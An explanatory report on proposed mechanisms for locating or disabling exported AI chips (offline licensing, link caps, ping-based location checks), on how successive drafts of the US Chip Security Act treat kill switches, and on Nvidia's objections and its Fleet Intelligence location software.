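The ten-day margin would keep the data centre running through most outages. But if the issuer deliberately refused a new licence to stop something dangerous, the owner would still have ten days of full use. Owners could build up the same kind of margin by saving licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

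The disruption may extend beyond the chips that go dark. If a developer is using all 10,000 chips for one training job, losing 333 on the first day could interrupt the whole job unless the software can continue without them or switch to spares.

A later CNAS working paper, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), states that offline licensing "does not imply an at-will remote shutdown capability" and does not advocate one. It is true that the issuer can't stop a chip in the middle of a licence. But the issuer can still decide that the chip will stop when the licence expires, and the owner gets at most 30 days' notice in this example. Petrie presents this as an advantage, because regulators who discovered a dangerous capability could revoke the use of chips simply by not issuing new licences.

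### Building the switch into the hardware

Firmware is cheap to change, but one flaw in it can affect every chip. In a critique of the CNAS and RAND designs, security engineer Rohlf (2024) argued that a government would probably find and exploit any such flaw. If the flaw let an attacker run arbitrary code, the same attack would work on every chip at almost no extra cost. He thought a useful design would have to make attackers pay again for each chip they unlocked.

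Petrie's 2025 design would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block controls a simple but necessary operation, such as addition or data routing, and stops it when the block's own usage allowance runs out. To get an unlicensed chip working, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of the transistors on an Nvidia H100.

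Each block generates its own random number, and the issuer signs a licence for that number. In one calculation, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block per day. At that rate, the data centre with 10,000 chips would need 20 million licences a day, or about 230 a second. If the chips held no spare licences, the data centre would stop working within about 12 hours of losing contact with the issuer. Elsewhere, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to allow time to repair a broken connection or bring in licences by satellite or on a storage device.

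Petrie would also fix the issuer's public key permanently in the circuits. This prevents a manufacturer from replacing the key with a firmware update, but nobody could repair the loss of the matching private key. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the private key, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places.

The other main hardware approach adds a separate guarantee processor inside a protective enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes it as a way to make verifiable claims about an AI chip's past and future behaviour. In the versions that Ansari reviews, the processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, monitors instructions and data, and can enforce an operating licence. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the processor can blow fuses that disable the chip. Unlike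 the expiry of a licence, this can't be reversed, so a faulty tamper sensor could destroy an honest owner's chip.

Some versions might not require a new AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers retrofitted hardware, firmware and software as well as processors built into new chips. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. The retrofit would require physical work on every server. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much performance the chip would lose if all its data had to pass through the extra processor.

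### Limiting speed and links

A government might want to prevent a buyer from training large models without switching off the buyer's chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it. A chip answering users' questions needs to exchange much less, because it mostly receives and sends text. Limiting how fast data can move between chips could therefore hinder training with little effect on ordinary use.

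RAND's version, the "Fixed Set", would allow fast communication only within a preauthorised group of chips and slower communication outside it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to everything else. Ansari reports another proposal, arising from a BIS request for comment, to limit traffic outside the group to less than 1 gigabyte a second.

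A cap that nobody can change after manufacture gives an outsider no continuing control over the chip. But in its December 2024 paper, CNAS prefers settings that the exporter can update, so that the rules can keep pace with AI development. Whoever signs those updates could tighten the cap later, perhaps enough to make a large group of chips useless for the work their owner bought them to do. If the owner had to install the updates, the signer would have close to the same power as a licence issuer.

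Evading a link limit may also take fewer tampered chips than evading a licence, which requires tampering with every chip. An owner might split a training job between several permitted groups and use a few tampered chips to pass combined results between them. An owner could also send data through the ordinary processors, though more slowly. Developers are also getting better at training over slow connections. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

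### Withholding updates

A manufacturer can already refuse to supply new firmware, repairs or technical help. The chip normally keeps running on its old firmware, so this is a slow form of pressure. The owner gets no fixes for security flaws, and new software may eventually stop supporting the chip.

The CNAS security module would make a refusal much more powerful. It would block any chip with outdated firmware, which would force owners to install fixes when researchers found a flaw. This is sensible, since an old flaw might let an attacker disable the licence check. But if the manufacturer made a new version compulsory and then withheld it from one customer, that customer's chips would stop, even if the firmware contained no disable command.

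### Two limits that reached the market

Nvidia tried to limit what buyers did with its chips in 2021, when demand from cryptocurrency miners was making gaming cards scarce. It designed the software for a new gaming card, the RTX 3060, to detect when the card was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the mining speed by about half. According to a Tom's Hardware report that February, an Nvidia spokesman said a "secure handshake" between the chip, its firmware and its driver (the software a computer uses to control the card) would prevent anyone from removing the limit.

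The following month, an Nvidia test driver removed the limit, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia beta driver removes GeForce RTX 3060 crypto mining limiter*. Two German technology sites confirmed that the card then mined at full speed. TechPowerUp concluded that the limit had existed only in the driver. Nvidia's later cards had a limiter as standard, but another developer's mining software could restore up to 70 per cent of their full mining speed, according to TechPowerUp.

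The mining cap shows that a manufacturer can ship a restriction to a mass market and that a single official release can undo it. Petrie warns that a single release could also undo licensing firmware, because if a signed version has a flaw, owners can keep using it on any chip that hasn't yet moved to a newer version. He also expects a licence check to be simpler to build than the mining cap, because it only has to count cycles, not recognise what the chip is working on.

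Intel has sold a product closer to offline licensing, called Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a processor they already have. According to Ansari, RAND treated it as a viable precedent. Rohlf notes that Intel had tried remotely enabled features before.

Intel's product is good evidence that licence checks can work in ordinary commerce, but weaker evidence that they can enforce export controls. A customer who doesn't pay still has a working processor and can do without the extra functions, whereas a smuggler with thousands of locked AI chips would have far more to gain from breaking the lock.

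### From locating a chip to disabling it

AI chips already on sale contain much of what an off switch would need. Petrie found that Nvidia's public description of the H100 includes signed firmware, protection against loading older versions, and the ability to revoke old signing keys. Nvidia's *HCC Whitepaper v1.0* describes the H100's support for confidential computing, which protects code and data while the chip is processing them. According to Ansari, the H100 also has counters for calculations, data transfer and power use, though Nvidia designed them for debugging and an owner could probably tamper with them.

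| Component | In shipping chips? | Needed for a ping-based location check? | Needed to disable a chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique private key and attestation | Yes | Yes | Helpful for proving which firmware a chip runs |
| Signed firmware and protection against older versions | Yes | Yes, for a trustworthy firmware version | Yes, for a firmware switch |
| Protected memory | Yes, but the spare capacity is unclear | Only for the private key | Yes, for Petrie's stored licences |
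| Usage counters | Yes, but not hardened against owners | No | Yes, for metered licences |
| Public key of someone entitled to stop the chip | None documented | No | Yes, for signed orders or licences |
| Code or circuits that halt work on an order, boundary or expiry | None documented | No | Yes |
| Enforced cap on links outside an approved group | No | No | Only for link limits |

A chip that requires signed firmware won't start if its firmware lacks a valid signature. This protects the owner from altered firmware, but it doesn't let an outsider stop a chip that has valid firmware. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that the company's GPUs have no kill switches. Public documentation alone is too limited for outsiders to confirm this.

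A location check and an off switch can share the chip's identity, its firmware protections and the system that delivers updates. They can also share a network connection, and CAIS Action Fund points out that chips already send out data on temperature and power use. But a chip can answer a ping without having any code that acts on the result. To turn the check into an off switch, engineers would have to add a rule for when the chip must stop, a way to verify that whoever applies the rule is authorized, and a link between the rule and an operation the chip needs to work.

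Building a basic remote off switch in firmware is a fairly small engineering job. Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version, though he had no access to the chips' internal designs. CNAS estimated 18 months to four years for hardware security that could withstand serious attackers. Ansari cites a further four years before enough chips in use would have it. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* similarly contrasts location checks, which could be introduced with little delay, with other mechanisms that may need years of research.

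Ansari rates software location checks as "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research. He places hardware off switches and remote disabling in a lower category, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Petrie's shorter estimate is compatible with that rating, because his firmware switch would not have to withstand tampering by an expert with physical access to the chip.

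The quick version of a kill switch would be a firmware update, which owners of chips already sold would have to install themselves, as with a location check. It would reach lawful data centres that keep their firmware current, but a smuggler could avoid it by staying on the old firmware.

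## What would the US proposals require, and do they allow a kill switch?

The main US proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to show that their AI chips have not ended up in China or another restricted country. No published version orders a kill switch. The first version, from May 2025, came close to ordering one. It would have required the Commerce Department to study ways of altering smuggled chips and then require any that it judged appropriate. Later drafts dropped that study and added a sentence under which Commerce does not have to require a kill switch but is not forbidden to. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill into the NDAA, the annual US defence policy law, but Congress had not yet passed it.

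### From a start-up lock to a location check

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, came closest to proposing an off switch. Reuters reported in early May 2025 that he was planning a bill that would have regulators write rules for tracking exported AI chips and for preventing chips without a proper export licence from starting up. The start-up lock would work automatically, without anyone sending an order. Chips already check the signature on their firmware when they start, so the lock would presumably add a second check, for permission to run. A chip that was already running would continue until its next restart.

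The bill that Foster ended up supporting left out the lock. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, introduced the Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the House version a week later, with Foster among the first co-sponsors. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, lists Foster as the bill's co-lead in the House.

Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given Commerce 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips, and on computers containing them, before export, re-export or in-country transfer, which moves a chip to a new user within one foreign country. Exporters would have had to report diversion, and Commerce could have kept a register of chips. The department would also have studied stronger mechanisms to add later, which could have included the start-up lock.

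### How the requirements changed

The bill then went through at least four rewrites. The first was a July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act*, meant to replace the whole text. In August, Huizenga prepared a version for that year's defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another version in March 2026, and in June Huizenga offered another for the next defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

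| Clause | Introduced, May 2025 | Draft, July 2025 | House committee, March 2026 | NDAA amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | Location verification | A reliable check for illegal diversion to a "destination of concern" | The same check, as far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations |
| Deadline for that requirement | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
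| Reports of diversion | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Commerce may make them compulsory |
| Record of each chip's location and user | Commerce may keep one | Commerce may keep one | Commerce may keep one | Commerce may keep one |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years | Within two years, then yearly for three years |
| After that study | Commerce must require what it finds appropriate | Commerce must require it | Commerce may require it | Commerce may require it |

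**What counts as a mechanism.** In May 2025 a "chip security mechanism" was any security mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, or any physical one. A kill switch would have fitted that definition easily. The July draft added four examples, which the June 2026 amendment keeps with small changes:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site;
- regular declarations by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for;
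- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server;
- any other mechanism that Commerce finds can show, with significant confidence, that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

The 2026 texts call the company declarations "attestations", meaning legal statements rather than cryptographic ones made by a chip. This option suits an American cloud company with data centres abroad. To use it, the company would have to keep continuous control of its chips, including their repair and disposal.

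The 2026 versions no longer require every mechanism to verify a chip's location, as the 2025 versions did. A mechanism only has to show whether somebody has diverted the chip, which an audit can do. The Commerce Department may also set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it could require location pings in Malaysia and accept declarations in Britain. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the official cost estimate for the committee's version, lists audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms.

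That flexibility could let Commerce choose something weak. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits are only required to be "periodic", not unannounced, so a data centre with notice could move incriminating equipment before the auditors came. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case support this objection.

**Deadlines.** If the June text became law in December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress a report on possible mechanisms within 210 days, by July 2027. It would then have to propose regulations by September and issue the final rule by December 2027. The original 180-day deadline for the report would have fallen in June. Rehman thinks a year is far too long for basic checks, though Commerce could move faster.

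The technical part shouldn't need the whole year. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Foster the tracking requirements were technically doable. Commerce has other work to do first, including consulting the public and deciding how the rules would apply in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad.

The requirement would cover chips exported, re-exported or transferred after it takes effect. It would not apply to chips in the United States, and it would apply to chips that have already been smuggled only if they were transferred again.

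**Reporting diversion.** The 2025 versions would have required an exporter to report promptly if it got credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Under the 2026 versions, a company would instead report when its mechanism could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce adds.

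This would catch more smuggling, because a company would have to report even if nobody had tipped it off, but it would also produce many more false alarms. A chip that hasn't moved can still fail a location check because it is switched off, a cable is broken or the network is slow. The 2026 texts would therefore give companies a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before they must report.

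The 2026 versions also have a narrower reporting duty. Suppose an approved buyer in Malaysia handed its servers to a different Malaysian company. The 2025 versions would have required the exporter to report this if it found out. The duty in the 2026 versions covers diversion to a destination of concern, so a change of user inside Malaysia might not trigger a report, although the ordinary export rules would still apply. The committee's version obliged Commerce to include the reporting duty in its final rule, but in June "includes" became "may include", so Commerce could now leave it out.

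All these versions would allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it would help enforcement now and could later help verify compliance with an international treaty. The drafters were apparently still unsure of the details in August 2025, as that month's draft included the bracketed question "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

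The June 2026 text widens the group of companies that must supply information for the record. The 2025 text would have required only holders of an export licence or other authorisation to answer Commerce's questions. The new text would require answers from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security, including Nvidia and the reseller that shipped the chip.

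The Congressional Budget Office expects these companies to have the information already. It estimates that the government would need ten extra staff and $12 million through 2031 for work such as writing regulations, processing licences and preparing reports. By comparison, Avellar and Grunewald's highest estimate for running landmark servers was $12.5 million for a single year. The office therefore seems to assume that companies, not BIS, would pay for any pings.

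The June text also lets Commerce waive any of the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice. Few situations would qualify, because Commerce would first have to find that the mechanisms were an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips.

### The study of how to alter smuggled chips

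The strongest evidence that the bill's sponsors once considered remote disabling is a provision on later mechanisms in the May 2025 version. It would have given Commerce a year to examine the feasibility, reliability and effectiveness of several methods, including workload verification (checking what kind of computing a chip is doing) and "methods to modify the functionality" of chips that someone had "illicitly acquired".

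That clause doesn't contain the words "kill switch" or "disable", and it also covers milder measures that would modify a chip's functionality, such as halving its speed or cutting its links to other chips. But stopping the chip is the most obvious change to make if a smuggler has it, and Foster's start-up lock would have been a natural candidate for the study.

If Commerce found any mechanism appropriate, the clause required it to mandate that mechanism on exported chips within two years of finishing the study. The clause used the word "shall", which in a US statute normally means "must". Commerce would have had to weigh the effect on performance, the risk of new security holes and the ease of tampering. If it then judged a kill switch appropriate, it would have had to require one without another vote in Congress.

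The study's purposes were also broad, covering efforts to "prevent, hinder, and detect" unauthorised use and any national security or foreign policy objective that Commerce considered appropriate. A department that wanted to stop a hostile government from using AI chips could have relied on that language even if the chips had not been smuggled.

The July 2025 draft almost certainly removed the clause about modifying chips' functionality, but this is hard to see in the file published by the House Rules Committee. The file runs deleted and inserted words together without marking either, so one deadline appears as "180 daysone year". The clause still appears in the file, a few pages before a new sentence on kill switches. Taken at face value, the file suggests that the draft ordered a study of altering chips while stating that it did not order a kill switch requirement.

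Comparing the July file with the May bill and the August draft clears this up. The May bill's list of methods to study has four items. The August draft, a clean text, has two: ways to prevent tampering, and any other method that Commerce considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. It omits workload verification and changes to functionality. The July file also has a new "or" after the item on tampering, which makes sense only if a single item was meant to follow it.

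The June 2026 amendment keeps the catch-all item, so Commerce could still study a kill switch as an "other method", though Congress would no longer order it to look at ways of altering chips. The item's purposes are also narrower. The July draft replaced "prevent, hinder, and detect" with detecting diversion alone, and the June 2026 amendment no longer includes the open-ended reference to national security and foreign policy.

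| Version | Study of ways to alter illicit chips | Must Commerce require mechanisms that it finds appropriate? | Wording of the kill-switch sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ordered | Yes | No such sentence |
| July 2025 | Almost certainly deleted | Yes | Nothing construed "as directing" |
| August 2025 | Absent | Yes | Nothing construed "as requiring" |
| June 2026 | Absent | No, it may choose | Nothing construed "to direct" |

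### What the kill-switch sentence does

The sentence is part of a rule of construction, which controls how officials and judges interpret the rest of a law. Under the June 2026 amendment, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The sentence also covers mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. "Meaningfully" was not in the 2025 drafts, so the sentence would no longer cover a mechanism that weakened security slightly.

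The list of examples doesn't include offline licensing, but the sentence should cover it because an expired licence would hinder the chip's functionality. The sentence would not cover an ordinary timed ping unless the ping noticeably slowed the chip or created a security vulnerability.

Because the kill-switch sentence uses the word "direct", it covers only what the Chip Security Act obliges Commerce to do, not what the law permits or forbids. Commerce could not claim that the Act had forced it to require a kill switch, but the sentence wouldn't stop it from choosing to require one under a power it already had.

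The three drafts that contain the sentence use "directing", "requiring" and "direct", which all concern duties rather than powers. A ban would use wording such as "the Secretary may not require a kill switch". Even changing "direct" to "authorize" would make a large difference, because then nothing in the section could give the Secretary the power to require one.

The kill-switch sentence had more effect in 2025 than it does now. The July and August drafts obliged Commerce to require any enhancement it had identified, so without the sentence, a finding in favour of a kill switch would have meant that Commerce had to require one. In 2026 "may" replaced "shall" in that clause, which leaves Commerce free to ignore its own findings. The sentence still limits how anyone can read the basic requirement to check for diversion. For later mechanisms, though, Commerce has little duty left for the sentence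 to cancel, and the sentence does not limit Commerce's discretion to require them.

Commerce could arguably use that discretion to require a kill switch. The definition of a chip security mechanism still begins with any security mechanism in software, firmware or hardware. The four examples follow the word "including", which American courts usually read as introducing a partial list. Commerce may require "additional mechanisms" as well as enhanced ones, and the catch-all item in the study concerns preventing unauthorised use, which a kill switch would do.

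A chipmaker challenging such a rule would have good arguments too. The June text's purposes for enhancements include detecting diversion, identifying smuggling intermediaries and keeping America's technological lead, and none of them mentions stopping a chip. Commerce would also have to prioritize reducing cybersecurity risk. And since Congress mentioned kill switches only to say that it wasn't ordering Commerce to require them, a judge might doubt that it meant to give Commerce that power by implication. Commerce would have an arguable case but could lose, and the word "direct" alone wouldn't settle the question.

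That discretion could last until around December 2033 if the law were signed in December 2026. The first study would be due two years after enactment, with three more at yearly intervals, and Commerce would have two years after each to impose new requirements. Rehman calculates that stronger mechanisms might take about four years to become compulsory in the worst case. Since "may" replaced "shall", Commerce might also never require them.

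Commerce already has powers outside this bill. Through BIS, it decides who gets an export licence and can attach conditions to it. The June rule of construction also provides that the section doesn't direct Commerce to limit its other enforcement authority under export law. The Chip Security Act would not settle whether existing law would allow a kill switch as a licence condition.

Under the rule of construction, the 2025 drafts also did not direct Commerce to mandate a "hardware-based" location check. That wording was awkward because a ping-based check relies on a private key inside the chip, so an opponent could have called the method hardware-based. The June text refers instead to a check that "requires physical changes to hardware". A firmware update makes no physical changes, so the new wording fits ping-based location verification much better.

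### From committee to the defence bill

The White House cautiously supported location checks in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan recommended that the Commerce Department and White House offices work with industry to explore using location verification features to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. This recommendation doesn't commit anyone to a rule, and it concerns where chips are, not shutting them down.

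The bill's supporters treated the plan as an endorsement. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said that the bill directly supported the plan's recommendations and had benefited from the administration's technical help. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, said it would advance the plan "by implementing location verification". He slightly overstated what the version before the committee required, since audits alone could satisfy it.

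The August 2025 attempt to attach the bill to the defence law failed, and the bill was still waiting for a committee vote the following spring. Accounts of that vote, on 26 March 2026, disagree about whether it was recorded. Bloomberg Law reported the same day that the committee had approved the bill by voice, which leaves no count of individual votes. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* carries a congressional action that lists a recorded vote, "by the Yeas and Nays: 42 - 0", and the Office of Congressman Bill Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS* gives the same result. The official record should settle this. House committees sometimes approve a bill by voice and hold the recorded vote later in the day, which may explain the difference.

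Huizenga's amendment of 28 June, if adopted, would give the bill a faster route into law, because Congress has passed the NDAA every year for more than half a century. The Senate was moving in the same direction. A news report of 15 July, republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks as *Tech* (2026), listed the Chip Security Act among three measures due to enter the Senate bill through the manager's amendment, a package of changes backed by the senators in charge of the bill. The others were the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of the most advanced AI chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. The technology industry opposed all three, and the administration had not yet taken a public position. China denounced the move, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global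 supply chains*.

Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the defence bill because of the war with Iran and the bill's cost. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version but the Senate still had only a committee version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Leaders of the two chambers therefore began to negotiate a joint text.

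Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose agreement the chip measures needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays Politico's report that Scott signalled support for them for the first time on 3 December, shortly before Jensen Huang testified to the committee. Elizabeth Warren also backs all three bills. She wants any chip that leaves the United States "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", which calls for locating chips but not controlling them.

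Faisal wrote on 4 December in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that the joint text could come out that week. Its version of the Chip Security Act would have Commerce require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", the same choice of mechanisms as in the June amendment. The negotiators may still have changed the kill-switch sentence or the powers around it. Three days later, the Senate had not passed the package, and Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the AI Overwatch Act, was urging it to do so immediately, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

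## Why did Nvidia reject kill switches, and what has it accepted since?

Nvidia rejected kill switches, arguing that any built-in way to disable a chip would eventually help an attacker and make customers lose trust in the company. It has not withdrawn that objection, but its position on tracking has changed a great deal. In December 2025 it announced optional software that can indicate where a chip is, and on 30 November 2026 it announced that some foreign customers would have to use it.

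### Reber's case against a built-in switch

David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, set out the objection in August 2025, a few days after China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip. His post on NVIDIA's blog, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, answered both the policymakers who wanted kill switches in GPUs and the people who suspected that the chips already had them. He relies on four premises:

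- A built-in control creates a single point of failure. Reber favours "defense in depth", which means layering safeguards so that one flaw can't bring down a whole system. A switch that worked on every chip would give an attacker a way past all the layers.
- Attackers would find the switch and use it. Reber calls it "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".
- A hardwired switch would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control", since a manufacturer can't rewire a chip after selling it.
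- Customers would lose trust in American technology, which would harm the US economy and national security.

Reber also lists machines that contain Nvidia GPUs, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. The list makes the danger look broader than it would be under anything Congress has considered. The Chip Security Act would apply to exports of the most powerful chips, and most scanners and radars probably use weaker ones.

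Much of the post concerns secrecy, but Reber also objects to control by outsiders. He describes kill switches as controls that can disable a GPU without the user's knowledge and consent, which would exclude a switch that the buyer had accepted in a contract. But he also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and a driver might know about the remote control and still object to it.

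Some advocates of kill switches point to phones, which their owners can locate or erase remotely. Reber replies that these are optional software features under the user's control. The distinction is fair because the phone's owner sends the command, whereas a kill switch on an exported chip would work against its owner. It also provides a test for Nvidia's later software, which is whether a customer can decline it.

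### What happened to the Clipper chip

Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls and data. Each chip had a secret key, and the government would keep a copy, an arrangement called key escrow. When two Clipper devices set up an encrypted call, they also sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which an agency with the escrowed key could use to decrypt the call. Only one commercial phone ever contained the chip, and it lost its political support, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a group that opposes the Chip Security Act.

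In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the access field. A checksum of only 16 bits protected the field, so a user could try some of the 65,536 possible values until a fake field passed. The user then had strong encryption that the government couldn't read. The center describes the flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the backdoor, but Blaze's attack did not let strangers listen in.

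Clipper is therefore better evidence about smugglers than about hackers. It suggests that owners with a reason to defeat a compulsory feature may succeed, which is also a worry about location checks. The Salt Typhoon attacks, in which Chinese hackers broke into US phone companies and reportedly reached their systems for court-ordered wiretaps, fit Reber's point better. In a brief comment in *Chips Security Act gains industry support*, the security engineer Alec Muffett warned that the bill would leave room for such attacks.

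Clipper and a kill switch share one important risk, which is key theft. A thief who copied the escrowed keys could have read every Clipper user's calls, and a thief who stole the signing key for a disable command could stop every chip that obeyed it. But Clipper gave access to messages and could not disable a device. It is also a poor comparison for ping-based location verification, in which no outsider needs a copy of the chip's private key.

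The markets also differ, since buyers who distrusted the Clipper chip in the 1990s could use other encryption, while buyers of the fastest AI chips have few other suppliers.

### How well the premises hold up

Reber is right that most kill switches would create a single point of failure. Someone with a stolen key could send a disable command, and with offline licensing, an outage at the licence issuer could eventually stop every chip. A failure in a location check would be less disruptive, because if the landmark servers went down, the regulator would lose its measurements but the chips would keep working.

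Nvidia's firmware-signing key is already a single point of failure, though. A kill switch would make theft of the key more dangerous because the thief wouldn't have to create a way to stop the chips.

Supporters of location checks have a good answer to the claim that attackers will find any secret access built into a chip, because timing a signed reply doesn't require any. The designers could publish the whole procedure, and an attacker who read it would learn only how to get a chip to sign a random number.

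That answer doesn't cover bugs in the code that handles the request. Any program that accepts messages from a network can have a flaw that lets a stranger do more than its author intended. Nvidia's release notes for version 1.3.0 of its own monitoring software include a fix to prevent SQL injection, a common attack that hides database commands in what should be ordinary input. The episode supports both sides, since the software had a weakness and Nvidia corrected it with a routine release.

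Software can be patched, which is also the main reply to Reber's point about permanent flaws. He writes about hardwired switches, but the location checks now under discussion would be software or firmware, and so would the quickest versions of an off switch. His description fits Petrie's 2025 design much better, which puts thousands of small switches in the circuits themselves.

Manufacturers can sometimes limit the damage from hardware flaws as well. Reber mentions Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors that researchers disclosed in 2018. Manufacturers reduced the risk with software and firmware updates, but some updates slowed computers, and fuller protection required new chips.

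Anyone who can repair a location check can also expand it into a kill switch. A check built permanently into hardware would be harder to expand, but also harder to repair.

The premise about trust is harder to test because it is a prediction about what buyers will do. The technology trade group ITI (2025) told Congress in a September letter that Chinese chipmakers could market their products as "tracking-free". US allies might then have to choose between faster American chips and Chinese ones they considered more private. ITI preferred the study of location verification proposed in the White House's AI Action Plan.

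Some companies seem willing to accept tracking. For *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) spoke to Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that new US rules would slow business with honest customers, but said his company would adopt Nvidia's tracking tool if it helped get sales approved. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

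Both examples concern location. A foreign bank or government would have much more reason to refuse a chip that Washington could switch off, so the argument about trust is stronger against kill switches than against location verification.

### Could a location check itself make chips less secure?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy goes further than Reber and argues that location checks are dangerous even without a kill switch. Manufacturers would sell the same chips at home and abroad, so an attacker who found a flaw in the check could locate chips that the American government, armed forces or critical infrastructure depend on.

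A timed ping would only place a chip within a region tens or hundreds of kilometres wide, which is little help to someone looking for a secret building. A central record would be far more useful to a spy because it could link each chip to a site and a user. The bill would allow the Commerce Department to keep such a record, so the center's concern applies more to the record than to the ping.

The center also warns that attackers could use the check as an entry point to disrupt or disable chips. This is possible, but the damage would depend on where the code runs. A flaw in a monitoring program might expose the computer that hosts the chip, while a flaw in the chip's firmware could affect the chip directly. Putting as little of the check as possible in firmware would reduce the second risk.

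Flaws in ageing chips are harder to fix, because a patch helps only if the manufacturer still writes it and the owner installs it. The center points out that security teams already struggle with products that no longer get updates, and that older chips could keep flaws that newer ones no longer have.

Later developments have weakened some of the center's other objections. It expected location checks to need extra components and more power, but Nvidia has since built its location tool as software for existing chips. It also wrote that manufacturers would "in effect" have to install a kill switch, but it based this on the clause about altering smuggled chips, which later drafts dropped.

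Supporters reply that companies needn't use a network check. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* stresses that the bill allows physical checks, and CAIS Action Fund notes that on-site audits would protect data centres that stay off the internet. This is a strong answer for the most sensitive sites, as long as Commerce accepts audits there. CAIS Action Fund adds that companies, not the government, would prove where the chips are. That would keep officials from accessing the machines, but Commerce could still ask for the results.

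### Who stands to gain

Nvidia earns money from exports, so it has reason to resist rules that make exporting slower or riskier. It may also be concerned about liability. Under export law, a seller's liability for what happens after a resale depends largely on what it knew. If location verification showed Nvidia that its chips were in China, the company would have a much harder time claiming ignorance.

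Some supporters of the Chip Security Act also have commercial interests. Six companies that sell tracking technology endorsed the bill in June 2026, according to the OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026). If it passes, exporters may need to buy such products.

Political commitments matter too. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy has long opposed encryption backdoors, which may explain why it compares location checks to the Clipper chip. CAIS Action Fund campaigns on AI safety, and some people in that field want governments to be able to limit chip use for reasons unrelated to smuggling. These commitments are a reason to give more weight to technical details than to broad claims that a check is "proven" or "infeasible", though they don't show that any argument is wrong.

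### What Fleet Intelligence does

Nvidia announced its monitoring software in December 2025, four months after Reber's post. It presented the software as a way for data centres to save energy and find failing parts, and did not mention smuggling. Customers could choose whether to install the software. Nvidia repeated that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

Reuters made the location function public. The software would time communications with Nvidia's servers and use the chips' confidential-computing features, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'*. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

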